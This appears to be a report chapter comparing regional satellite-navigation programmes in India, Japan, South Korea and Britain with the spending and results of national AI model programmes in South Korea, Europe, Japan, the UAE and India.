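Geography helped China too. Satellites above the equator are high in the sky over Guangzhou but low over northern Russia, where hills and buildings block them more easily. Russia could cover its own territory with 18 GLONASS satellites, only a quarter fewer than the 24 needed for global coverage. A regional stage is more worthwhile for a country nearer the equator, or for one that can use inclined orbits well.

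GLONASS collapsed after a funding cut that BeiDou never faced, so steady funding may explain China's success just as well as building in stages does. A regional system whose owner had less money or patience would be a fairer test of the staged approach.

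## Smaller systems in India, Japan and South Korea, and the one Britain cancelled

India's system is a fairer test of the staged approach. The government approved it in 2006, gave it a small fraction of what Europe spent on Galileo and stopped at the regional stage. For more than eight months of 2026, the system could not provide positions to anyone. Japan, South Korea and Britain have also looked for something cheaper than a global constellation. Japan built satellites to improve GPS and is adding more so that it could manage without GPS. South Korea is about to build its first satellite. Britain paid for a study and then decided not to build.

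### Why India needs only seven satellites

The satellites in India's system, NavIC, take a day to circle the Earth, like most of BeiDou-2's, and so stay over one region. The design has seven satellites, three geostationary and four on tilted orbits. Nearly all are above the Indian horizon at any time, so if two or three fail, a receiver in the open can still receive signals from the four it needs.

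India put some of its seven satellites in tilted orbits, which carry them well north or south of the equator, so that a receiver's movement north or south can be distinguished from an error in its clock. If all seven stayed above the equator, they would form a single arc across the southern sky as seen from Delhi, and a receiver that moved slightly north would get further from all of them by almost the same amount. A clock error also changes every measured distance equally, so the two effects would be hard to tell apart.

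Indian press reports usually give the budget approved in 2006 as ₹1,420 crore, or 14.2 billion rupees. By March 2017 the cost had reached ₹2,246 crore, according to the Wikipedia article *Indian Regional Navigation Satellite System*. That 58 per cent overrun is not much smaller than Galileo's during construction. In dollars the cost rose only from about $310 million to $345 million, because the rupee had fallen. Press reports in 2007 gave 2012 as the target date, but India launched the first satellite in July 2013 and the seventh in April 2016.

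### Failed clocks and late replacements

The clocks soon began to fail. Each of the original satellites carried three imported atomic clocks and needed only one, but by early 2017 the first satellite had lost all three. *India Confirms NavIC Down to Three Working Navigation Satellites*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that six satellites have lost every clock and that the Swiss firm SpectraTime made them. The count is plausible because it matches the number of older satellites that the government lists as retired or able only to broadcast messages. A satellite without a working clock can still send storm warnings to fishing boats, but receivers cannot use its signal to measure distance.

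SpectraTime also supplied clocks for Galileo, which had enough spare clocks and satellites to get through its own early failures. NavIC had only three satellites more than the minimum.

Two of the replacements never reached their intended orbits. In August 2017 a rocket's heat shield failed to open and trapped the satellite inside. In January 2025 the satellite NVS-02 reached space but could not fire its engine to climb to its final orbit. Including the latest launch, India has put up twelve NavIC satellites, which were in the following condition in early December 2026:

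| Condition | Satellites |
|---|---|
| Sending full navigation signals | 4 |
| Able only to broadcast messages | 5 |
| Never reached the intended orbit | 2 |
| Retired | 1 |

Four NavIC satellites were also working in July 2025, when the space minister, Jitendra Singh, told parliament that the next one, NVS-03, would launch by the end of that year (PTI's *Only four of 11 NavIC satellites provide PNT services Jitendra Singh* (2025)), but it did not. In March 2026 the last working clock on one of the four failed. In July 2026 Singh acknowledged in a written answer that three satellites could not provide a basic positioning service (Business Today's *Only three satellites left active* (2026)).

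The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) launched NVS-03 on 30 October and put it into service on 3 December. IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026) quotes ISRO as saying that four satellites had restored the service. Moving the satellite into place and testing it took about five weeks. If ISRO had launched it in December 2025 as promised, it would have been working before the March failure, and NavIC would probably have had no gap in service.

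### NavIC as insurance

NavIC's timing service continued with three satellites, as The Week (2026) reported, because a receiver whose position is already known, such as one on a telephone mast, needs only one satellite to get the time. A ship could also have found its position in principle, because its height is known, which leaves one fewer unknown to solve for.

The government said users faced no security or operational vulnerability. In February it had told parliament that NavIC was tracking more than 10,400 locomotives and that over 40,000 fishing vessels carried its receivers, according to Telangana Today's *NavIC tracks 10,400 trains, 40,000 fishing vessels; disaster alerts operational* (2026). The armed forces also lost little, because almost every modern military receiver uses signals from several constellations, as an article on defence in The Week (2026) explained.

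All this is reassuring only because GPS and the other foreign systems were working. India built NavIC in case they became unavailable, whether or not the story about GPS in the Kargil war is true. If Washington had denied GPS over the region that summer, when NavIC had only three working satellites, Indians could still have used the open signals from Russia, Europe and China. But the only encrypted signal whose keys India controls is NavIC's, and it could not give positions with three satellites, nor could NavIC's open signal.

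NavIC is still a weak backup. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, said after the October launch that it needed at least four satellites, and seven for uninterrupted, highly accurate service (Prokerala's *India now has 4 navigation satellites*). One of the present four, IRNSS-1B, was launched in April 2014 with a design life of ten years. If its last working clock fails before the next launch, NavIC will again be unable to give positions.

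India plans three more satellites, which would bring the total to seven if all the current ones survive. PTI's *Navigation satellite NVS-03 ready for launch* (2026) noted that Singh gave no dates for them in August. If they launch at the six-month intervals he had promised a year earlier, the last would go up in spring 2028. NVS-03 carries an Indian atomic clock as well as bought ones, so a faulty batch from one supplier should do less harm.

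NavIC weakens the case that building a regional system first is enough to lower risk. India got a working system for little money, as China did with BeiDou-2, but replaced its satellites too slowly to keep it working. India had no collapse in funding like Russia's, so the main causes seem to have been faulty parts and late launches. An AI fallback could fail unnoticed in the same way if officials used American models every day and never tested their own.

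### Japan's satellites overhead

Japan's Quasi-Zenith Satellite System (QZSS) began as an improvement to GPS. Tall buildings in Tokyo can block all but a strip of sky overhead, and GPS satellites are seldom in that strip. So Japan designed an orbit that keeps a satellite close to the zenith, the point straight up, for about eight hours a day.

The orbit takes a day, like those of NavIC, but is slightly elliptical, so the satellite's height varies between about 32,600 and 38,900 km. A satellite moves slowest when it is furthest from the Earth, and Japan placed the highest point in the north, so each satellite spends about 13 hours of every 24 north of the equator. Its path on a map is a lopsided figure of eight, with a small loop over Japan and a large one over Australia. Three satellites spaced eight hours apart keep one high over Japan at all times.

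The satellites, which Japan calls Michibiki, also transmit signals that match those of GPS in frequency and timing, so a phone can use one as an extra GPS satellite. The first therefore had some value from its launch in 2010, before the four-satellite service began in 2018. A single NavIC satellite was much less useful to a driver, because early phones could not receive its signals.

Japan later decided to expand the constellation to seven satellites so that at least four would stay in view and the system could give positions without GPS. The expansion was originally planned for 2023. Xinhua's *Japan launches H3 rocket carrying positioning satellite* (2026) still describes Michibiki as a way to enhance GPS accuracy, while Cheetham (2026), in *JEO 21*, a newsletter on Japan's space industry, describes the latest satellite as a step towards "GPS self-sufficiency".

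### The launch failure of December 2025

Japan's H3 rocket failed in December 2025 with Michibiki 5 aboard, and the satellite was lost (Dinner, 2026, *Japan's H3 rocket bounces back from failure*). News On Japan's *H3 Rocket No. 9 Successfully Launches Japan GPS Satellite* attributes the accident to a problem with the structure that held the satellite on the rocket. Japan's space agency lists two failures in the H3's first ten flights, including this one, according to Jspace News' *Japan's H3 rocket after ten flights, explained* (2026).

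The H3 did not fly again until June 2026. Michibiki 7 launched on 11 August, when five satellites were in service. Cheetham expected it to enter service six or seven months after launch, so Japan should have six working satellites early in 2027. Japan will have seven only when it replaces Michibiki 5. With six in service, a receiver with an open view should often be able to pick up four, but there would be few to spare, and a tall building could easily block one.

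Europe turned to SpaceX partly because it had no rocket of its own ready, while Japan had its own rocket but lost the cargo when it failed. Owning a launcher removes the risk that a foreign supplier will refuse, but not the risk of accidents. After an accident, a country with only one type of rocket has to wait while engineers find the fault.

The accident did hardly any immediate harm to users, because they still had GPS and five Michibiki satellites. Japan's original aim was to improve GPS, and each new satellite makes it a little better for Japanese users, so a missing one makes positioning only slightly less accurate. India wanted an independent system, and NavIC's value as one depends heavily on whether it has a fourth satellite.

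Japan has also pursued independence without quarrelling with Washington. The last two satellites carry equipment for the US Space Force, under a programme that SatNews' *U.S. Space Force and Japan Complete QZSS Hosted-Payload Program* (2026) describes as complete. This gives the United States a small stake in the system. That stake would do little to protect Japan if the United States wanted to deny it GPS, but neither government has planned for that. An ally like Japan is more likely to need a substitute because GPS has failed or a third country has attacked it.

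The cost of Japan's system is harder to establish than NavIC's. In 2013 Japan ordered three satellites from Mitsubishi Electric for about $526 million, excluding launches, ground stations and the later expansion. Even without those, each satellite cost more than three times what India had spent per satellite on the whole NavIC programme by 2017.

### South Korea's plan for 2035

The Korean Positioning System (KPS) has the largest planned budget of the regional programmes. *한국형 위성항법시스템 위성 1호기, 이렇게 생겼다* (정, 2026) gives a figure of 3.7234 trillion won, roughly $2.6 billion, for eight satellites and the rest of the system between 2022 and 2035. The official aims are to keep national infrastructure running reliably and to develop new industries that need very precise positioning, such as self-driving vehicles.

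South Korea's first launch has already been delayed from 2027 to September 2029. The government changed the plan for the first satellite in May 2025 and moved the later launches in August 2026, but kept 2035 as the completion date (정, 2026, *누리호 5호기 발사 승인, 2035년까지 KPS 위성 8기 배치*). That leaves about six years to launch the other seven satellites. India launched its first seven in less than three years, so the schedule is feasible if nothing much goes wrong with the first satellite.

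Engineers reviewed the complete design of South Korea's system between 24 and 27 November 2026. Construction of the first satellite was to begin straight afterwards, according to *‘한국판 GPS’ 최종 설계 점검 돌입... 완료 즉시 위성 1호기 제작·조립* (김, 2026). The programme is nearly five years old and has no satellite yet, though its two-year delay before the first launch is modest compared with Galileo's.

The United States has helped South Korea with its system, though it once tried to stop Europe from building one. In May 2021, around the time of a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to cooperate on making KPS and GPS work together. Washington had less reason to worry by then, because it had settled the main dispute with Europe in 2004, and an ally that consults American engineers when designing its signals is unlikely to choose one that overlaps M-code.

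This cooperation also suggests that South Korea is not mainly worried about the United States cutting off GPS. It is more familiar with disruption from North Korea, which has repeatedly jammed GPS near the border. KPS will help less against jamming than its price might suggest, because a nearby jammer can drown out its signals too. South Koreans may benefit more from its precise everyday service than from protection against jamming or an American cut-off.

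### Britain's exclusion from Galileo

Britain's case differs from the others because a supplier refused it. As an EU member, Britain had helped fund and design Galileo and build its satellites. After the 2016 vote to leave, the European Commission began excluding British officials and companies from work on the encrypted government signal. In January 2018 the Commission's secretary-general wrote that British involvement in sensitive discussions about Galileo's future "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system.

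That phrase comes from the UK government's *Technical Note* of May 2018, in which Britain asked for guaranteed, unrestricted use of the encrypted signal, the right to make the security modules in receivers, a place at security meetings, and permission for its companies to bid for secret work. In return, Britain offered money and the continued use of tracking stations on the Falklands and Ascension Island. It accepted that only members should decide when to restrict the service, except where British infrastructure was involved.

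The British government argued that permission to use the signal was not enough, because it would not rely on a system for weapons unless British experts could check how it worked. EU negotiators were willing to discuss use of the signal under a separate agreement, as non-members can have, but would not let an outsider take part in secret development. The EU was therefore firmer about withholding the work and inside knowledge than the signal itself. Britain had been a member when the EU adopted its access rules in 2011. Full Fact's *Where does Brexit leave us with regards to the Galileo project?* (2018) reports that by December 2018 the British government had stopped seeking access for military purposes.

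Britain was nevertheless denied access in the sense used for GPS and AI. Agence Europe reports that the British government no longer has access to the encrypted service and that British industry cannot take part in developing Galileo, while ordinary users keep the open signals. British forces had been preparing to use the encrypted service, which was still unfinished in 2026, but did not yet depend on it.

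Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo by the usual estimate, and did not get it back. In December 2017 it had agreed to leave EU space assets out of the financial settlement. Britain said it did so on the understanding that it would keep full access, but the agreement did not state that condition clearly enough to help it later. Under Leicht's plan for an AI consortium, members that left would also forfeit their contributions. They would be better off than Britain if they could take a copy of the latest model weights with them.

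### The study of a British system

In August 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May told the UK Space Agency to work out options for a national system and set aside £92 million for engineering and design. In December a minister told Parliament that building one could cost £3–5 billion over ten years. Ministers thought running it would then cost about as much each year as Britain was paying towards Galileo, roughly £200 million.

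The £5 billion estimate looks low. At the exchange rate of the time, it was about €5.6 billion, almost exactly what the EU had expected Galileo's construction to cost when it took over the whole bill in 2007, and Galileo ended up costing more. British engineers had worked on Galileo and could have learned from its mistakes, but they would also have had to replace contributions from a dozen other countries.

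By March 2020 the study had cost about £45.5 million, according to UK Parliament's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems* (2020). On 24 September the government announced that it would end the programme in its existing form. The UK government's *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK* cites a Cabinet Office study that found Britain needed to look at more options before it could identify one that gave value for money. Britain has not returned to a conventional global system of its own, though the government called the change a reset.

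According to the UK government's *Space Based PNT Programme*, a successor programme asked more than 170 organisations for new ideas and received 20 responses. It considered satellites in lower orbits, including those of OneWeb, a bankrupt communications company in which the government had agreed that July to invest $500 million. OneWeb had not designed its existing satellites for navigation. The government later awarded six businesses a total of about £2 million for more studies.

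The original case for a British system rested on an estimate that losing satellite navigation would cost the economy £1 billion a day. A £4 billion system would therefore pay for itself by preventing four days of complete loss, but it could do so only if GPS and Galileo's open signal both failed and the British signal survived. A severe solar storm or a widespread jamming campaign might well disable all three. If the United States denied Britain access to GPS, the British could still use Galileo's open signal for free.

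### Clocks and radio masts

Britain has since put most of its money into ground-based systems. The UK government's *UK Space Strategy*, published in September 2026, commits £248 million to a National Timing Centre and £71 million to a radio navigation network called eLoran. The £248 million seems to combine £68 million announced earlier in a UK government package for navigation and timing with £180 million announced in March 2026, which RNT Foundation's *UK Invests £180 Million in National Timing Centre to Back Up GNSS* (2026) reported.

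The timing centre will keep atomic clocks at secure sites and distribute the time by cable and radio. This will give telephone networks, banks and electricity grids a substitute for satellite time without launching any satellites, but it will not help drivers or ships navigate.

eLoran works on the same principle as satellite navigation, with transmitters on tall masts. A receiver needs three of them, since it does not calculate its height. The signals have a frequency of about 100 kHz and therefore a wavelength of 3 km. An efficient antenna for such waves has to be very large, which makes a powerful jammer hard to hide in a van. The transmitters are also far more powerful than a satellite's and much closer, typically hundreds of kilometres from the receiver instead of 20,000 or more. The drawback is accuracy, usually 10 to 20 metres at best, because land and sea slow the waves by different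 amounts and operators have to measure and correct for this.

Britain ran a prototype eLoran service for ships until the end of 2015, when neighbouring countries shut down transmitters it relied on. The government now wants a network that gives positions from British transmitters alone. It aims for initial operation by 2028 and full operation by 2030, according to GovConExec. Lord Vallance, the science minister, has promised that the network will also work with foreign eLoran systems.

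The UK government has kept a small interest in satellites. Its *UK Space Strategy Annex* includes a competition, within a £52 million ESA programme, for ideas about a regional system combining satellites and ground transmitters. In the strategy, the government promises only studies by 2030, to inform a later decision.

The government now estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost £1.4 billion for a day and £7.64 billion for a week. The weekly figure is less than seven times the daily one, so its economists evidently expect people to find workarounds. Better clocks and ground transmitters should reduce these losses whatever causes the outage. They do much less for armed forces abroad, although the strategy includes eLoran transmitters that troops could take with them. King's College London still describes Britain as heavily reliant on American systems for navigation and timing,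 and calls delivery of the government's plans "thin".

### What each country bought

The figures below cover different periods and different shares of each programme, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Programme | Money | Intended benefit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavIC | ₹2,246 crore (about $345 million) to March 2017 | Independent positions in and around India | Basic service from four satellites, with no spare |
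| QZSS | About $526 million for three satellites; total higher | Better GPS, later independent positions | Better GPS; full constellation delayed |
| KPS | 3.72 trillion won (about $2.6 billion) planned | Independent and more precise positions by 2035 | No satellite yet |
| Study of a British system | At least £45.5 million, within a £92 million budget | A choice about whether to build | Cancelled |
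| British timing centre and eLoran | £319 million committed | Time and positions without satellites | In development |

None of these programmes gives its country the full independence that Europe gets from Galileo's open signal, which works worldwide. India came closest to a bargain. By 2017 it had seven satellites in orbit at an average of about $50 million each, including the ground system, and had spent less than 3 per cent of what Galileo and its related services cost up to 2020. South Korea's plan works out at over $300 million per satellite on the same basis. But part of India's saving came from having too few spares. One more working satellite would have kept the service going in early 2026, and would probably have cost a small fraction of what India had already spent on the system.

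Japan spent more per satellite and got a useful service sooner, because it started with something GPS users wanted every day. That also made delay less harmful. If Japan had cancelled the expansion after 2018, drivers in Tokyo would still have had a better signal, whereas South Korea will get little from its spending if it stops before it has four satellites.

Britain's study cost between 1 and 3 per cent of the estimated price of building the constellation. Britain learned enough from it to avoid a commitment it could not justify, and kept some engineering knowledge for later. It could do without its own system because other countries continued to broadcast open signals free. The £319 million for clocks and eLoran is about 8 per cent of the price of a £4 billion constellation, and should protect more of the British economy against jamming than a constellation would. However, British forces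 still depend on Washington for the keys to encrypted GPS.

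## What middle-power AI programmes have spent and produced

Published totals for government AI funding often combine money that has been announced, money committed in a budget or contract, and money already spent. Auditors have reported on Galileo for two decades, but most national AI programmes are less than three years old and few have published accounts.

The widest survey is the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched in April 2026. The first edition covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of its authors. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) raised the count to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-year.

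CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets a low bar for including a project. The government must have made a documented decision and contributed something material, such as money or computing time. The project must also serve a stated national interest and involve computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset. The minimum public contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset, but CNAS also admits projects with no published budget if they look substantial. Projects that exist only as a signed agreement count the same as working ones. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as contracts that only buy access to a commercial model.

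The number of projects is a poor guide to effort. India has 11, more than any other country, but CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money. The top ten countries account for about 90 per cent, and the totals for other countries rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars each. CNAS warns that these totals mix early plans with money already spent, because its sources don't consistently separate them.

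Even a working project can have a misleading budget. CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At Leicht's price of nearly $100,000 per chip, including the building, 4,000 chips would cost about $400 million. The $3.54 billion equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced in January 2025 for its entire three-year digital government strategy. If that is where the figure comes from, most of the money is for things other than the AI cloud.

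### How many projects have foreign partners

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Across both kinds of project, the share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April.

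That 37 per cent probably overstates the share of projects that are independent. Under CNAS's rules, a supplier of essential hardware counts as a partner. But the entry for A.X K1, a model from South Korea's SK Telecom, lists only Korean partners, although the company trained it on Nvidia chips. The entry for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish supercomputer, lists only Spanish and EU partners and doesn't specify the chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China becoming wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

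Many models have foreign origins too. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but are now used in six countries. About 40 per cent of model projects train a model from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign ones. All of these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3.

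### What the main programmes are for

Most of these governments never tried to build models as good as the best American ones, so it would be unfair to judge them all by that standard.

| Programme | Main aim | Public money and its stage |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's frontier project | A frontier model | 4.6 trillion won (about $3.4 billion), in the 2027 budget |
| South Korea's national model competition | At first near-frontier models, now mainly use in industry and government | About 120 billion won ($89 million) of chip rental for the second half of 2026 |
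| EU gigafactories | Computing power for training very large models | €20 billion, announced in 2025 |
| Mistral (France) | Commercial models that can also serve as a European fallback | Mostly private money |
| Japan's national model | A large domestic model, partly for robots | About ¥1 trillion over five years, a plan reported in 2025 |
| Sarvam (India) | Indian languages and speech | Computing time from a ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) national programme |
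| Falcon (UAE) | At first very large open models, later smaller ones and Arabic | No separate published total |
| Lumen Sovereign (Britain) | A model that banks, defence firms and utilities can run themselves | Computing time from a £500 million programme |

### South Korea's contest between model teams

South Korea has the best-documented programme. In June 2025 the government launched a national competition to produce a model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five teams and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages, giving the remaining teams more chips each time.

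One early result was A.X K1, which SK Telecom released in December 2025 with open weights. According to CNAS's entry, the model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token, or word fragment. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips it obtained itself. The main training run took about 73 days.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

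6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ operations that Schwab and colleagues use as their threshold for a frontier developer. SK Telecom's next model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

The best independent comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines nine tests of coding, science, long documents and other work into a single index. These are scores from the version it was using in August 2026, number 4.1.1:

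| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 60 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 52 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, South Korea | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, South Korea | 42 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, South Korea | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, South Korea | 31 |
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research, South Korea | 22 |

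The Kimi K3 and first K-EXAONE scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*. The scores for the four models in the competition come from Edaily, a Korean news site, and the Solar Pro 4 score comes from a second Edaily report. The Qwen score comes from Willison (2026), a software developer's blog.

LG made progress, gaining nine points in about eight months. But Motif 3's score was only 78 per cent of Kimi K3's, and Solar Open 2's was 62 per cent. Neither model was close to 95 per cent, although a ratio of index scores is a crude measure of performance and the government may have had another measure in mind.

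The Qwen result is more awkward for South Korea because Alibaba's model is free to download and has only 27 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth as many as A.X K2. A South Korean ministry that only wanted a capable model on its own machines could have used Qwen, which is better than A.X K2 and runs on far fewer chips. But it would have had to accept the risk that a Chinese model contained a hidden backdoor, and it would have had no assurance that Alibaba would publish the next one.

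### Why the highest-scoring team lost

In August the government eliminated Motif, the team with the highest score. The science ministry had just announced that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif objected and asked to see the detailed marks (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

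The marking scheme explains much of the result. Benchmarks were worth 40 points out of 100, expert assessments 35 and user evaluations 25. The Artificial Analysis index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. If the ministry converted index scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only four points of the final mark. A team could make up those points with more customers or a better plan for putting its model to use, and officials said Motif was weaker on usability.

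Some people had suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests. Artificial Analysis investigated at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

The decision makes sense if the government mainly wanted Korean companies and offices to use Korean AI. SK Telecom can put a model in front of its own customers, and Upstage has the web portal Daum. But the decision is hard to defend for a contest whose stated target was 95 per cent of the world's best performance. The marking scheme favoured adoption, which the government had emphasised less than performance at the launch.

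The state's contribution up to then was small. Officials estimated that renting chips for the three remaining teams would cost about 120 billion won in the second half of 2026, or 40 billion won per team. That excludes the teams' own spending, and SK Telecom has not disclosed what A.X K1 cost.

### South Korea's frontier budget for 2027

By the autumn the government had concluded that the competition could not reach the frontier. Officials said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April, had changed the scale of the race. They announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won of public investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the project should compete with leading Chinese open models. The state would buy shares instead of giving grants, so the public could share in any returns. Participating companies would have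 to match its investment.

South Korea's parliament passed the budget on 2 December. It keeps 9.4 trillion won for the science ministry's AI work, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and talent for a top-tier model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The September proposal had 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for training researchers (서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). These add up to 4.675 trillion, so the apparent cut of 100 billion won may only be rounding.

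*'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung promised that amount, about $16 billion, for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, and 4.7 trillion won for South Korea's own model. Only the 4.7 trillion won is comparable with other countries' spending on models.

The money is committed, but almost none of it has been spent because the project is due to start in March 2027. The chip budget is about $285,000 per chip, almost three times what Leicht allows for a Blackwell chip and its share of the building. Vera Rubin chips are newer and faster than Blackwell chips, and the budget may also cover servers, networks and running costs. Even so, the figure suggests that outsiders could be underestimating the cost of a frontier project.

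South Korea's project will have roughly $7 billion if companies match the state's contribution in full. Leicht's Moonshot plan would cost about $500 billion over four years and use 3 million chips. South Korea is therefore testing whether a country can come near the frontier for much less money, with 10,000 very good chips and better methods. China's developers have done well with fewer chips than their American rivals, which gives the idea some support. But if Leicht is right about what the frontier costs, South Korea's project is far too small.

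The competition will continue alongside the new project, with two finalists due in February 2027. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public offices to drop the competition's models if the frontier project succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Teams that are not current finalists can also apply for the new funding (Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*), so Motif could apply.

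South Korea may find it harder to attract users than funding. The government plans to spend 250 billion won in 2027 on a free public chatbot and other services that run on Korean models. It has chosen groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to provide them. Officials expect to rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips and say this would be enough for 10 million users a day, but nobody knows how many Koreans will prefer the service to ChatGPT. It could still be a valuable fallback if a foreign service disappeared, because it would already be running and have engineers who knew how to maintain it.

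Korean AI companies have asked the state to buy more of their products. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should become their first customer and keep its own development of public chatbots to a minimum. Young firms often have good technology but cannot win contracts without a track record.

### Mistral and the EU's gigafactories

The French developer Mistral is the closest Europe has to a national champion in AI, though private investors have provided most of its funding. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment. Its other shareholders include Nvidia and several American venture capital firms.

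Its Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, according to AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's catalogue of models. The model does best on knowledge work, with 40.6, and worst on science, with 13.0. The 26 is not comparable with Motif's 47, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests between versions. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* gives LG's first model an estimated 14, against 22 on version 4.1.1, most likely because of the newer tests. Mistral's score may therefore be about as good as those of the Korean teams, although in August no Mistral model scored as high as Motif 3.

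Mistral has done better at attracting users. The French government is giving civil servants a tool based on Mistral's technology, and Mistral's open models tie with Google's as the second most common starting point for other countries' national models. These users mostly want a decent model that they can run under their own control, so a score well below the frontier matters less to them.

The EU has concentrated on computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It expects private investors to provide much of the money. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest.

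The €20 billion fund may be enough for five gigafactories, depending on which cost estimate is right. It would give each one €4 billion, which is within Woodward and Rogoyski's range for a cluster of 100,000 processors. At Leicht's price per chip, the five would cost about $50 billion, more than twice the fund. Galileo's planners also relied on private investors, and lost years before discovering that the companies did not want the risk. An AI data centre is easier to finance because it can rent its chips to paying customers from the start, but investors may prefer to serve American AI companies unless the EU reserves some capacity for European ones.

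The smaller AI Factories, which are mostly upgrades of public supercomputing centres, are further along. Spain's 1HealthAI, for example, has a total budget of $97.1 million. It will give researchers and companies computing time, but it is not meant to train a frontier model.

### Japan and the UAE

Japan and the UAE have the largest disclosed totals but no model near the frontier. Motif 3, the best model from outside the United States and China in August, scored 47 on the same index, so every Japanese and Emirati model scored lower.

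Japan began by subsidising domestic cloud companies and lending computing time to several developers at once. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a more concentrated plan. The government would provide about ¥1 trillion over five years for a new company, with SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks among its backers. The company would build a model with around a trillion parameters and use it partly to control robots and factory machines, where Japanese manufacturers have useful data. The model would be larger than any of the Korean models whose size is public, but about a third the size of Kimi K3. Size is a poor predictor of quality, as the small Qwen model shows.

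The UAE started earlier and briefly did better. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the best open-weight models in the world. It had 180 billion parameters, used all of them for every token, and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about twice as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K1 more than two years later. The institute has since focused more on Arabic and on small models that run on modest hardware. Falcon shows that a rich middle power can get close to the leading open models for a few months, but staying there takes much more money.

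The institute trained Falcon 180B outside Abu Dhabi, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud service. The UAE's larger investments since then have gone into data centres at home, but mostly with American partners. In May 2025 it announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology group, is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle. The campus would give the UAE income and some influence over its tenants, but most of the chips would run American models for American companies.

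### Models for local languages and public offices

Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, has a narrower goal than the Korean or Japanese developers. In April 2025 the Indian government chose it to build a national model and promised it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Sarvam presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. It designed them for Indian languages and for speech, which matters because many Indians would rather talk to a government service than type. Its technology also provides voice services for Aadhaar, the national identity system.

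A general index with mostly English questions is a poor measure of whether Sarvam has succeeded. A better test would compare its answers in Tamil or Marathi with those of the best American models at the same price. American models have improved quickly in Indian languages too, so Sarvam's advantage may not last. Even then, its model would have the benefit that an Indian agency can run it on machines in India.

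Switzerland has a small example of the same benefit. Apertus, a model Swiss researchers trained from scratch, is well below the frontier. CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and that the result was better than Meta's Llama Scout. Officials could not have sent those documents to a foreign server, so they could not have used the best American models for this job.

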